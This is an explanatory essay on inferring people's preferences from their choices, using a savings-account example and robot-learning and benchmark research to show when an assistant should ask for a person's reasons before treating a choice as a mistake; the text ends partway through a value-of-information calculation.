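# Asking people for their reasons before calling their choice a mistake

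## Why a choice alone does not show a mistake

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do and say. Economists have long done it with survey and market data. Since about 2000, machine-learning researchers have also done it through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for goals that would explain a record of someone's actions. Here, an assistant is a system that infers what a person wants from their choices and words, and may act on the inference. It will eventually encounter a choice that looks wrong, so its designer has to decide whether it should correct the person, go along with the choice, or ask why.

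Take a person who keeps £20,000 in an account paying 1% a year. The assistant has a record of another account that pays 4%. The difference comes to £600 a year before tax, and the person leaves the money where it is. At least five things could explain this:

1. A false belief. The person thinks the 4% account locks money away for a year, and it doesn't.
2. An unusual preference. The person would happily give up £600 a year to stay with a bank that lends only in their own town. "Unusual" means just that the assistant gave this aim little prior probability.
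3. A hidden constraint. The £20,000 secures a loan from the same bank, and the loan terms forbid a withdrawal.
4. A slip. The person filled in the transfer form last month, closed the page one click too early, and thinks the money has gone.
5. An error in the assistant's world model, meaning its own beliefs about the facts. The 4% rate ended in March.

The five explanations call for different responses. A sentence of information would correct the false belief, and a reminder would be enough for the slip. The local bank and the loan are reasons to leave the account alone, and the expired rate is a reason to fix the assistant's records. Attributing error means concluding that a choice fails to serve the person's own aims, instead of treating it as evidence of those aims. Only the false belief and the slip would justify that conclusion, but in all five cases the bank's records would show only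 that no transfer was made.

### Noisily rational choice

The usual way of reading aims off choices already allows for some error. It assumes that people tend to pick what is best for them and that they miss more often when the options are close. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the standard form, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its expected value to the chooser:

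P(a) = exp(α × EU(a)) / Σ exp(α × EU(b))

EU(a) is the expected value of option a as the chooser sees it, and the sum runs over every available option b. The number α sets how closely choices follow value. At α = 0 the person picks at random, and as α grows without limit the person always picks the best option. With only two options, the probability of choosing each one depends, for a given α, only on the gap in value between them.

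*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) finds that the two research traditions use nearly the same equations but interpret the noise differently. Economists attribute the apparent randomness to considerations that the chooser can see and the observer can't. An early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning treated it as error in optimising. An unlikely choice may therefore be a slip or may reflect a hidden constraint, and the formula fits equally well either way.

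In the savings account example, α = 1 and one unit stands for £200, so moving the money is worth 3 units. From this we subtract the chance, as the person sees it, that the new bank locks up the money, multiplied by how much they would dislike that. Person A thinks a lock-up is very likely but would mind it only a little. Person B thinks it is unlikely but would mind it enormously, perhaps because a house purchase depends on having the cash at a week's notice.

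| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of a lock-up | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dislike of a lock-up | 5 | 45 |
| Value of moving, as the person sees it | 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 | 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 |
| Probability of staying | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Probability of moving once the person believes 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

Suppose the true chance is 0.1. If we tell A this, moving becomes worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 units to A, who now moves with probability 0.92. B already believed it, so telling B changes nothing. Only A was making a mistake, but we couldn't tell that from their account histories.

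Any belief and dislike that multiply to 4.5 give the same behaviour as the two savers', such as 0.5 and 9 or 0.3 and 15. As Rawat and Rust explain, choice frequencies reveal only the differences in value between options. Here the logarithm of 0.82/0.18 gives the gap of 1.5, but that one number is not enough to determine both the belief and the dislike.

An analyst can get around this problem by assuming a value for one of the unknowns. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. An assistant that does this sets the chance at 0.1 for everybody, solves for the dislike, and gets 45 for both A and B. It misses A's false belief and instead records an intense fear of lock-ups, which it will go on respecting for years. The assistant could instead assume that everybody minds a lock-up about as much as A does. It would then infer a belief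 of 0.9 for both, and B would look badly misinformed.

Such an assumption is sometimes safe. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis that could recover servers' beliefs about where to aim, because it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game. Saving has no goal that is equally safe to assume. There may also be more than one probability to recover. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's entire world model, along with its reward, as only partly determined by behaviour.

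Choice data is still useful. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. We can also treat A and B as one type of customer when predicting what they will do next month, without losing accuracy, as long as their beliefs and the accounts on offer stay the same. If either changes, the predictions may fail, because reward functions that fit past behaviour equally well can imply different behaviour in a new environment. A saver who has just learned the true odds is, in effect, in a new environment.

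More data of the same sort, such as ten years of monthly statements from A and B, won't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. If two worlds produce the same record but have different best actions, a procedure that uses only the record behaves identically in both. Its probabilities of choosing correctly in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

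A different kind of data might tell the two savers apart. If both were offered a bond that paid the same extra interest but was certain to lock up their money, it would be worth 3 − 5 = −2 to A, who would take it with probability 0.12, and 3 − 45 = −42 to B, who would never take it. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested the general idea in simulation by adding choices with stated odds to choices where the chooser had to judge the odds. This made the chooser's utilities recoverable in principle, but in practice, with the number of choices held equal, it narrowed the estimates by less than 1%. A better-designed set of offers might do more, which Helzner leaves to future work. Still, few people would want an assistant that kept offering them bonds to find out what they were like.

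### Dropping the assumption that people are nearly rational

People deviate from good choices in systematic ways, but all of the above assumes that they choose well apart from noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can still infer without that assumption.

We can model a person as two parts: a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions, biases included. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not work out the reward function from that alone, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. To prove this, choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Someone who saves money might therefore want the interest, hate it, or want nothing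 at all, and each hypothesis fits the behaviour perfectly if the planner is strange enough.

Most results of this kind go away when simpler explanations get more weight, but surprisingly this one doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward together. By that measure, three absurd accounts of a person are about as simple as any account can be: the person wants nothing and acts by reflex, the person wants only to do exactly what they do and always succeeds, or the person wants only to do the opposite and always fails. Worse, any sensible account has an opposite of about the same length. For example, B might dread a lock-up and sensibly avoid it, or long for one and always act against that longing.

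The results about the absurd accounts and the mirror images are proven for any programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign or picking a maximum, and it is hard to think of a reasonable language that can't. The paper's further claim, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, is a conjecture. The support for it is qualitative. Stating how biased a person is in every situation takes a great deal of information, and people's own verdicts about rationality differ between cultures and even within one person. The argument doesn't need the conjecture, because a tie in length is enough to rule out using simplicity to pick the sensible account.

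People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which are prior beliefs about what a person is likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and which observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann leave open which assumptions are needed and how few would be enough, though they have some hope that a small set will be sufficient with enough data.

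An appendix tries one approach, using a poker hand as an example. Alice holds a full house and calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be fond of Bob, want him to win big, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the better hand. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning would distinguish them if one could look at it and be sure what its parts meant.

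Nobody can inspect a saver's reasoning directly. The nearest substitute is a rationale, which is the reason a person states for a choice, whether or not it produced the choice. But answering a question is also an action, so the theorem applies to the answer too, and there is some planner under which everything the person says about their reasons is false. Listening to reasons therefore needs its own normative assumption, roughly that people mostly mean what they say about why they acted. This assumption is more modest than "people are nearly rational", and outsiders can partly check it. Letting people judge their own rationality is riskier because, as the paper notes, their judgments can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

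### Asking for the missing number

Economists faced the part of this problem that concerns beliefs well before assistants existed. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that research on decisions under partial information "cannot prosper on choice data alone", and his example has the same structure as that of the two savers.

Manski uses the ultimatum game as an example. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses and leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people like fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two possible aims with three possible beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Some proposers care only about their own payoff, and others care equally about both players' payoffs. For four of the six types, the best offer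 is exactly half. One of these is a purely selfish player, who offers half because he thinks the chance of acceptance rises from zero to certainty as the offer rises from nothing to half.

His second case is about schooling. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what more education would earn them. A researcher who assumes they take it into account can wrongly conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings. As with A, an error about beliefs leads to a strange finding about tastes.

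Manski is skeptical of solving this problem by assuming rational expectations. People trying to learn the true odds face the same difficulties as an economist with a dataset, and labour economists still disagree about the returns to schooling, so it seems optimistic to expect eighteen-year-olds to have them right. He proposes asking people for their subjective probabilities and combining the answers with the choice data. This works well for the savings account. When asked for the chance that the new bank would lock the money up, A says 90% and B says 10%. Dividing 4.5 by each answer gives a dislike of 5 for A and 45 for B, so one number from each person is enough to tell them apart.

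*Subjective Expectations* works out the method for two-option choices and applies it to smoking. It shows that people's stated expectations can identify how biased their beliefs are, and that combining those expectations with their choices can identify the model's remaining parameters. The data are survey answers in which people estimated their own chances of survival.

An assistant can infer the probability from bets instead of asking only under a strong condition, even though bets put money behind the answer. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) restates the known result that choices don't identify beliefs unless preferences are state-independent, meaning that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. The savings account breaks this condition. If the bank locks up B's money just before the house purchase, a spare £100 in cash is worth far more to B than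 it would be otherwise, so B will pay well above the expected payout for a bet that pays out in that case. B will then look like A if the assistant reads the price as a probability. The paper proposes one extra observation that shows whether a reported belief differs from the real one and in which direction, but doesn't fully recover the real belief.

Probability questions are also limited because the assistant must already know which probability to ask about. The question about lock-ups separates A from B, but it doesn't help with someone whose savings secure a loan, someone who thinks the transfer went through in August, or someone who knows that the 4% rate has ended. For those cases, the assistant would need to ask a more open question. Manski mentions verbal probes, in which people describe how they decide, but sets them aside because he had no experience with them.

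### What people make of someone else's odd choice

When people are free to explain a puzzling choice in their own words, they give several of the five explanations. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman were building a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together, and they wanted to compare its explanations with human ones. In their Experiment 2, people saw a small map with the route someone took to lunch. In one version (31 participants), the walker follows the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, then turns off and eats at a doughnut shop, although another doughnut shop is nearer to the starting point. In the other (40 participants), the walker goes the long way round to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. Participants had no information about the walker's tastes or knowledge. They wrote explanations, which the researchers sorted into four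 categories.

False beliefs and preferences both ranked high, above temptation. One participant wrote of the doughnut eater, "He did not know there was a closer location." Another suggested that he liked the second shop better. For the long way round, a typical explanation was that the walker had been heading for the noodles and found the place shut. Few answers fell outside the categories the program could represent, and in both versions the program's three leading explanations matched the participants'. The program ranked temptation lower because temptation accounts for these routes only if the walker's liking for the café and liking for doughnuts are balanced within a rather narrow range.

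Experiment 1 used the same two routes, but its 120 participants learned that the walker knew all the facts, and they had already seen the walker choose the café twice. When they rated ready-made explanations, they gave the highest ratings to those involving temptation, either yielding to it or avoiding it. The comparison is imperfect because rating a list differs from writing freely and a false belief was no longer possible. Even so, the favoured explanation changed with the background information while the route stayed the same.

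The walker was a line on a grid, so the study can't show whether anyone's explanation was right. It does show that people treat an odd choice as ambiguous and don't immediately assume it was a mistake. Every participant had to guess the walker's reasons, because nobody could ask the walker.

### What a stated reason adds

Suppose the assistant starts out thinking A and B equally likely. Each month, the saver has a 0.82 chance of staying put under either possibility, so seeing the saver stay leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Then the saver remarks that the new bank would hold the money for a year. If six in ten people like A would say something similar, and one in twenty like B (the figures are invented), the odds become 12 to 1 in favour of A. The remark shifts the odds when ten years of bank statements couldn't, because A and B act alike but differ in what they are likely to say. *Provenance and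 Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* allows for this, since its proof covers only passive records, and direct, reliable declarations can distinguish the two possibilities.

A person's reasons can also reveal a possibility the assistant had not considered. An assistant calculating from beliefs and dislikes would not have come up with the loan secured on the savings, or the form the saver closed one click too early, but the saver can mention either when explaining the choice.

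Asking for a reason helps tell A from B only if two conditions hold. First, the person must be able to report the reason. People sometimes can't, and if A and B would both give the same respectable-sounding explanation whatever had moved them, the answer leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Second, the assistant must be able to interpret the answer. "I like to be able to get at my money" could come from A, who thinks a lock-up is likely, or from B, who thinks a lock-up would be a disaster. If the assistant takes the sentence as a simple preference for easy access, it will again group A with B and treat A's own words as support for doing so.

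## Noticing an unexplained choice and finding what to ask about

An assistant can't question everything a person does, so it needs some sign that a choice doesn't fit what it believes about them. Then it has to find the part that doesn't fit, because a broad question like "Why do you bank the way you do?" is hard to answer. The methods below come mostly from robotics, where a person shows a robot how to do a household task and the robot has to work out what mattered to them. These methods only find something to ask about. Deciding whether the answer would be worth the interruption takes a separate calculation.

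### When every hypothesis fits badly

A program that infers goals normally compares its hypotheses with one another, so it favours the least bad one even when all of them are wrong. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) wanted a robot to detect when this happens. In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's list of things people might care about doesn't include height above the table. A standard program will still treat the push as evidence for something on the list.

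Programs usually fix α, the number for how closely choices follow value, in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate it together with the person's goal, updating a joint probability over both after each push or demonstration. If some hypothesis about the goal explains the behaviour well, α is high. If α is low under every hypothesis, the person's choices look random whichever goal we assume, which suggests that their real goal is missing from the list of hypotheses.

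Suppose our assistant assumes that everyone correctly believes the chance of a lock-up is 0.1, and considers only dislikes of up to 10 units. Even at a dislike of 10, moving the money is worth 3 − 1 = 2 units, so with α = 1 the saver would stay put in any given month with probability 0.12. If each month is a separate decision, the saver would stay put for three months with a probability of about 1 in 600, compared with 1 in 8 for a saver who chose at random. The estimate of α therefore falls towards 0, which serves as a warning to the assistant.

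The check weakens as the range of hypotheses widens. If we let the dislike go up to 50, a value of 45 gives three months of staying a probability of 0.55, so α stays high and the check finds no problem. That is fine for B, but A's false belief goes unnoticed. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may want something that isn't on the robot's list while their behaviour still fits something that is, and the robot will then mistake the mismatch for noise. They think only a lot more input from the person would reveal the gap. Their experiments covered arm movements with small sets of hypotheses.

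### Comparing two choices that should have matched

A low α also doesn't show what is missing. One way to get a hint is to compare two situations in which the person behaved differently for no stated reason and see what else differed. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) turned this into an algorithm in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*. The robot starts with an instruction, such as "throw away the can", and demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. The algorithm then works as follows.

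1. A language model reads the instruction and picks out the features of each scene that matter for it, such as the can and the bin.
2. The algorithm compares pairs of demonstrations. It flags a pair if the two movements are more than a set distance apart (0.2 in the experiments) although step 1 gave the same result for both scenes. The instruction can't explain a difference like that.
3. The language model, here GPT-4, receives a list of what the two scenes share and a list of how they differ. The prompt asks which preferences probably caused the change in behaviour, with a confidence score for each and a total of 1.
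4. The algorithm computes the entropy of those scores, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and highest when the candidates are equally likely. Below a threshold of 1.0, the algorithm adopts the top candidate. Otherwise it asks the person to describe their preference in words.
5. The language model repeats step 1 with the preference included, and the robot learns the task from the new set of features.

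In a trial with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the demonstrator walked the robot over a shirt on the floor but steered it around a drill. The researchers meant to convey a preference for avoiding electronics. The robot later went around a laptop it had never encountered in training and walked across a pair of trousers.

The same steps would work on bank records. Suppose a saver has asked for the best return and last spring moved £3,000 as soon as a better rate appeared. This year a better rate appears, but the saver leaves £20,000 where it is. The request for the best return doesn't explain why the saver moved one sum and not the other. A language model might suggest that the saver wants quick access to a sum this large (probability 0.4), is loyal to the present bank (0.3) or dislikes the paperwork (0.3). The entropy of these probabilities, using natural logarithms, is 1.09. This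 is above the threshold, so the assistant asks. Because the saver did move the £3,000, the assistant can ask specifically what is different about the £20,000.

The threshold is fairly arbitrary. Peng and colleagues chose 1.0 based on a test in which entropy was higher for tasks with personal preferences, such as a favourite food, than for tasks where most people would want the same thing (p = 0.005). They don't say whether the unit is bits or nats (the unit natural logarithms give), and for some lists this determines whether the system asks a question. Scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80 nats, which is below the threshold, or 1.16 bits, which is above it. The scores are also the language model's own estimates. Their entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its scores over the preferences it listed, and it can be very low even when the list leaves out the right answer.

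The evidence for the guessing part of the method is mixed. The researchers simulated nine scenarios in which a robot arm picked up, placed or swept objects. Each scenario had a hidden preference, such as avoiding hot surfaces. The arm always used the model's top guess without asking anyone. It tended to do better than arms trained without the inferred preference, but the gain was statistically significant in only four of the nine scenarios.

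A study with 12 people then tested asking. Participants read short background stories, such as having guests over for dinner, and told the robot what they wanted both by describing their preference in a sentence and by correcting the language model's list of relevant features by hand. They rated the sentence as less mentally demanding (t(11) = −2.46) and less physically demanding (t(11) = −2.54), and the differences were much larger for feeling rushed (−7.40), frustration (−8.48) and effort (−8.99). Their ratings of how well they had done did not differ significantly. Peng and colleagues admit it isn't surprising that writing a sentence is easier than going through a list of up to 48 object types and 17 colours and textures.

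A more useful result is that robots trained on the participants' sentences did better than robots that had to guess. The researchers scored the robots against lists that the same participants had corrected by hand, so one sentence recovered much of what a person would otherwise have specified item by item. The study didn't test whether the entropy trigger fires at the right moments for real people, because every participant had to give a preference as part of the procedure.

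### Looking for what the person may have neglected

Peng's method needs two choices that clash. A single habit can also be puzzling, especially if the person is careful about some aspects of a task and seems careless about another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but passes the laptop at varying distances. They may not mind how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they may mind but have had too much else to think about.

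Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, changes the noisily rational formula so that a person can be careful about one thing and careless about another. The probability of a demonstration τ becomes

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) measures feature i over the whole movement, for example distance from the laptop, and θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature. The new term, βᵢ, is a separate rationality coefficient for each feature. It works like α but measures how consistently the demonstrations reflect that one feature. Since βᵢ and θᵢ appear only as a product, the formula can't distinguish a person who is indifferent to the laptop (θᵢ near 0) from one who forgot about it (βᵢ near 0). Savers A and B were indistinguishable for much the same reason.

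The method doesn't try to separate the two from the record. It looks for features where the problem might arise and asks about those. People who are attending to a feature tend to keep it steady, so its variance across demonstrations is low. High variance suggests neglect or indifference. What counts as high depends on the feature, so the researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator was attending to it and when they weren't. The program then considers every set H of features that the person might have neglected:

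P(H | variances) ∝ P(H) × Π P(σᵢ² | oᵢ)

The product runs over all the features. σᵢ² is the observed variance of feature i, and oᵢ is 0 if the feature is neglected under H and 1 otherwise. The program chooses the most probable set and tells the person what it is.

For the savings account, imagine that the assistant has records of five accounts the saver has opened over the years. All five allowed withdrawals at any time, but their interest rates were all over the place. Suppose a spread of rates this wide has a probability of 0.6 if the saver neglects the rate and 0.1 if they attend to it. For the withdrawal terms, which never varied, the figures are 0.1 and 0.7. If all four combinations are equally likely at the start, we get:

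| Features neglected | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Interest rate only | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Withdrawal terms only | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.11 |

The assistant would therefore tell the saver that it is unsure how to handle the interest rate. In the robot version, this sentence follows a fixed template, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and the person then gives more demonstrations with that feature in mind. The program treats the new demonstrations as careful about the named feature and less careful about the rest, and assumes the reverse for the earlier ones.

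To avoid pointless questions, a language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, and it is instructed to remove doubtful ones too. This worked well in simulation, where the discarded objects were an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker that the simulated person didn't care about. But this step matters for people with unusual tastes. An assistant that screened bank accounts this way would probably remove "lends only in the saver's own town", and then it could never ask about that feature, even if it was the saver's main reason for choosing the account.

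Merker and colleagues tested the robot's question on 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand. Each person taught the robot in three conditions. In the first, it only asked for demonstrations. In the second, it began by carrying out the movement it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about, which was distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed starting set, used the combined set to train the robot's estimate of what people want, and measured how much the movements it rated best improved.

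| Before the demonstrations | Change in normalised reward | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 |
| Robot showed its current movement | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| Robot named the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 25.6 |

Naming the feature worked better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), although the changes were small relative to the range of rewards across the test movements. After watching the robot move, participants often misjudged which feature it had wrong. Workload didn't differ significantly. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance, so people didn't clearly find it more pleasant to be told exactly what the robot was unsure about.

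The positive figure depends on how the program weighted the demonstrations. When it weighted them all equally, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as with no guidance. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies the weighting, because without it nobody knows what the person was attending to. That seems right, and it means much of the benefit of a specific question came from the program taking into account what the person had been asked. The demonstrations also changed, as people relaxed about the features the robot hadn't named.

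The study's design also favored the method in two ways. First, the robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when the detection step picks the wrong one. Second, the researchers told participants all four objectives at the start and repeated them before each condition. This meant nobody was in the position of the person who doesn't mind where the laptop is, although the original problem was telling that person apart from the forgetful one. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could name the feature and ask whether it matters before requesting any demonstrations.

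Even when the sentence named the right feature, people understood it in opposite ways. Some took uncertainty about distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than before. Others kept as far away as they could. The standard deviation of that feature in the laptop task rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with it. People could also misunderstand an assistant that says it is "unsure about access to your money".

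### Leaving room for a false belief

Neither method includes false beliefs about the world among its hypotheses. Peng prompts the language model only for "high-level preferences". Merker's formula allows for a person not caring about a feature or not paying attention to it, but it assumes that the person sees each feature as it really is. Both methods would misread saver A, who wants the interest and pays attention but is wrong about the lock-up.

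Adding false beliefs to Peng's method would take one more line in the prompt and could change whether the assistant asks. The scores in the table below are invented, and the entropy is in nats.

| Candidate explanation | Preferences only | With a false belief allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Wants quick access to the money | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Thinks the new bank would hold it for a year | not considered | 0.45 |
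| Is loyal to the present bank | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Dislikes the paperwork | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.39 | 1.02 |
| Result | Records a preference for access | Asks |

In the first column, the assistant is confident only because the main rival explanation isn't on the list. The later steps would need to change too. Peng's algorithm adds whatever it learns to its list of things that matter to the person. "Thinks the new bank would hold it for a year" doesn't belong on that list, because it is a belief the assistant should check, and it could stop mattering to the person as soon as they hear otherwise.

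Merker's method would need a bigger change. We could replace φᵢ(τ) in the formula with the value the person *believes* the feature has, which adds a third unknown to the product of βᵢ and θᵢ. The person could then attend to each feature, neglect it, or attend to it with a mistaken belief about its value, so four features would give 81 combinations instead of 16.

A larger problem is that variance is a poor sign of a false belief, because people can be consistently wrong. Suppose the saver with five easy-access accounts chose them because they thought, wrongly, that every other kind of account charges a large fee for withdrawals. The withdrawal terms never varied, so the calculation above treats them as the most carefully considered feature. The resulting question would be about the interest rate and would miss the false belief about fees, which is the one worth asking about.

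A false belief can also produce high variance in the wrong place. A demonstrator might mistake a black chopping board for the laptop. They keep a steady distance from the board while their distance from the real laptop varies, so the program correctly flags the laptop and reports uncertainty about it. The demonstrator then takes even more care to avoid the chopping board. Further demonstrations can't fix this, because the same belief shapes all of them. The robot would have to ask which object the person thought was the laptop. In the savings case, the equivalent question is what the person expects to happen to the money if they move it.

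### Can a model work out the misconception?

To put a false belief on the list, an assistant first has to think of it. *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how well language models do this. The benchmark, released in February 2026 as SynchToM and renamed BASIS in a later revision, contains 390 invented cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about software, 100 about education and 70 about cultural differences. In each case, a user gives an instruction based on a mistaken belief. For example, one user wants to dissolve a jar of sesame paste in boiling water to make the broth for a Chinese hot pot, thinking it works like a stock cube. The paste is actually an oily dipping sauce and won't dissolve.

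The model of the user is again the noisily rational formula. In principle, the assistant can use Bayes' rule to work backwards from the user's actions and look for a common misconception that would make them sensible. The models being tested don't have to follow this calculation. They receive the instruction, what the user can see, and 0, 5 or 10 turns of the user's attempts, and must then explain the user's belief, describe the user's background and propose a solution. Another language model marks the answers against a checklist written for each case.

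The first version of the paper tested eleven models, all since overtaken by newer ones. The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the eleven, with the four subject areas weighted equally.

| Model | Belief, 0 turns | Belief, 10 turns | Solution, 0 turns | Solution, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 69 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58 | 66 | 48 | 69 |
| Kimi K2 | 55 | 65 | 47 | 69 |
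| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 53 | 36 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26 | 33 | 12 | 31 |

Watching the user for longer improved the solutions far more than the explanations of what the user believed. GPT-5 gained 26 points on solutions and 9 on beliefs. A model can often work out a solution from ten turns of failed attempts without being able to identify where the user went wrong, which is a problem if an assistant needs to ask about the misconception. When GPT-5 had only the instruction, it was worst at identifying the belief in the area of personal preferences, which is the closest to the savings account. It scored 42 there, compared with 71 for cultural differences. The marking is reasonably stable, since the marker, Qwen3-32B, gave the same belief score as GPT-5.2 in 72% of a set of comparisons and was within one point in 98%.

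Ruan and colleagues also gave three models the correct belief and user background before they answered, and the models' solutions improved. When the researchers supplied a belief and background from a different case, all three did worse than with no such information. So a wrong theory about someone's mistake can be worse than no theory, which is a good reason to ask the person before acting on a theory.

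The benchmark makes the misconception easier to find than it would be in real life. The user states a goal, which the assistant can take as given, as in the tennis study. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 rate whether the user's behaviour pointed to only one belief, as part of a quality score, and they regenerated cases that scored badly. This check is meant to catch cases like savers A and B. Every user in the benchmark is mistaken, so a model that assumed everyone was mistaken would lose no points. A good score therefore shows that a model can name a misconception when there is one, but it gives little evidence about whether the model would accuse B of having one.

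The revised paper adds evidence from 100 real conversations between programmers and coding assistants. The researchers removed repetitive conversations, chose the 100 at random from those with more than eight turns, and had software engineers read them. In 53, the programmer's instruction was complete and correct. In the other 47, it left out something necessary, contained an error, or both. The engineers traced 25 of these to the programmer's limited view of the project and 17 to preferences or past experience that had led to a wrong assumption. An assistant that always presumed a misconception would have been wrong in more than half of the conversations.

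The assistants in these conversations had the opposite fault. In 22 of the 47 flawed cases, they just carried out the instruction. In 16, they asked a question, but about an ambiguity within the programmer's mistaken picture of the problem. They noticed the real gap and acted on it in only 9. In one of the benchmark's software cases, a developer can't connect to a database from the command line and asks for the file paths of the security certificates to be rewritten, but the program isn't passing the certificates on at all. An assistant could ask which folder the new paths should start from, get a clear answer, and be no closer to the fault. With saver A, the equivalent is to ask, "Shall I look only for accounts that don't lock your money away?" A would say yes, and would still believe that the 4% account locks money away.

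## Deciding whether the question is worth its cost

Even a well-chosen question may not be worth asking, because it takes up the person's time and the answer may not change what the assistant does. The assistant should ask when the value of asking, meaning the loss it can expect to avoid by hearing the answer before it acts, is greater than the burden of the question.

The idea of estimating the value of information before gathering it comes from statistics and decision analysis. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which studies when software agents should ask for clarification, traces it to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied the same kind of reasoning to software that offers people help. His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability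 that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in a calendar entry.

Horvitz starts with two options, acting and not acting, and two possibilities, that the user wants the help or doesn't. The expected utility of each option changes in a straight line as the probability rises, so the two lines cross at one point, and above it the system should act. In terms of losses, the crossing point is

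p* = (loss from acting wrongly) / (loss from acting wrongly + loss from wrongly doing nothing)

Asking adds a third line. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than a wanted one, so asking is best when the probability that the user wants the action is in the middle range. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting. LookOut users could set both. Horvitz assigns a utility to the dialogue, but when an assistant asks for reasons, we can work that utility out from how reliable the answer is likely to be.

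### The savings account

Suppose the assistant has narrowed the explanations for the saver's choice to two: a false belief about lock-ups (probability 0.6) or an unusual preference (0.4). It can treat the choice as a mistake and move the £20,000, or treat it as a preference and leave the money alone. The right decision costs nothing. Moving the money when the saver had a good reason to leave it costs 10 units, and leaving it when the saver was misinformed costs 6. A unit is still £200, so 6 units is two years of lost interest.

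Without asking, the expected losses are:

- treat it as a mistake: 0.4 × 10 = 4.0
- treat it as a preference: 0.6 × 6 = 3.6

The assistant should therefore leave the money alone and accept an expected loss of 3.6. Horvitz's threshold leads to the same choice, since 0.6 is just below 10 / (10 + 6) = 0.625.

Now suppose the assistant asks, and the answer points to the true explanation 90% of the time, whichever one is true.

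1. The answer points to a false belief with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The probability of a false belief rises to 0.54 / 0.58 = 0.93, so the assistant moves the money. This is wrong in 0.04 of all cases, which adds 0.04 × 10 = 0.40 to the expected loss.
2. The answer points to a preference with probability 0.42. The probability of a false belief falls to 0.06 / 0.42 = 0.14, so the assistant leaves the money. This is wrong in 0.06 of all cases, which adds 0.06 × 6 = 0.36.
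3. The total is 0.76, so asking is worth 3.6 − 0.76 = 2.84 units, or £568.

The same steps work for less reliable answers.

| Answer is right | Loss when it points to a false belief | Loss when it points to a preference | Total | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 2.84 |
| 60% | 1.60 | 1.44 | 3.04 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 3.60 | 0 |

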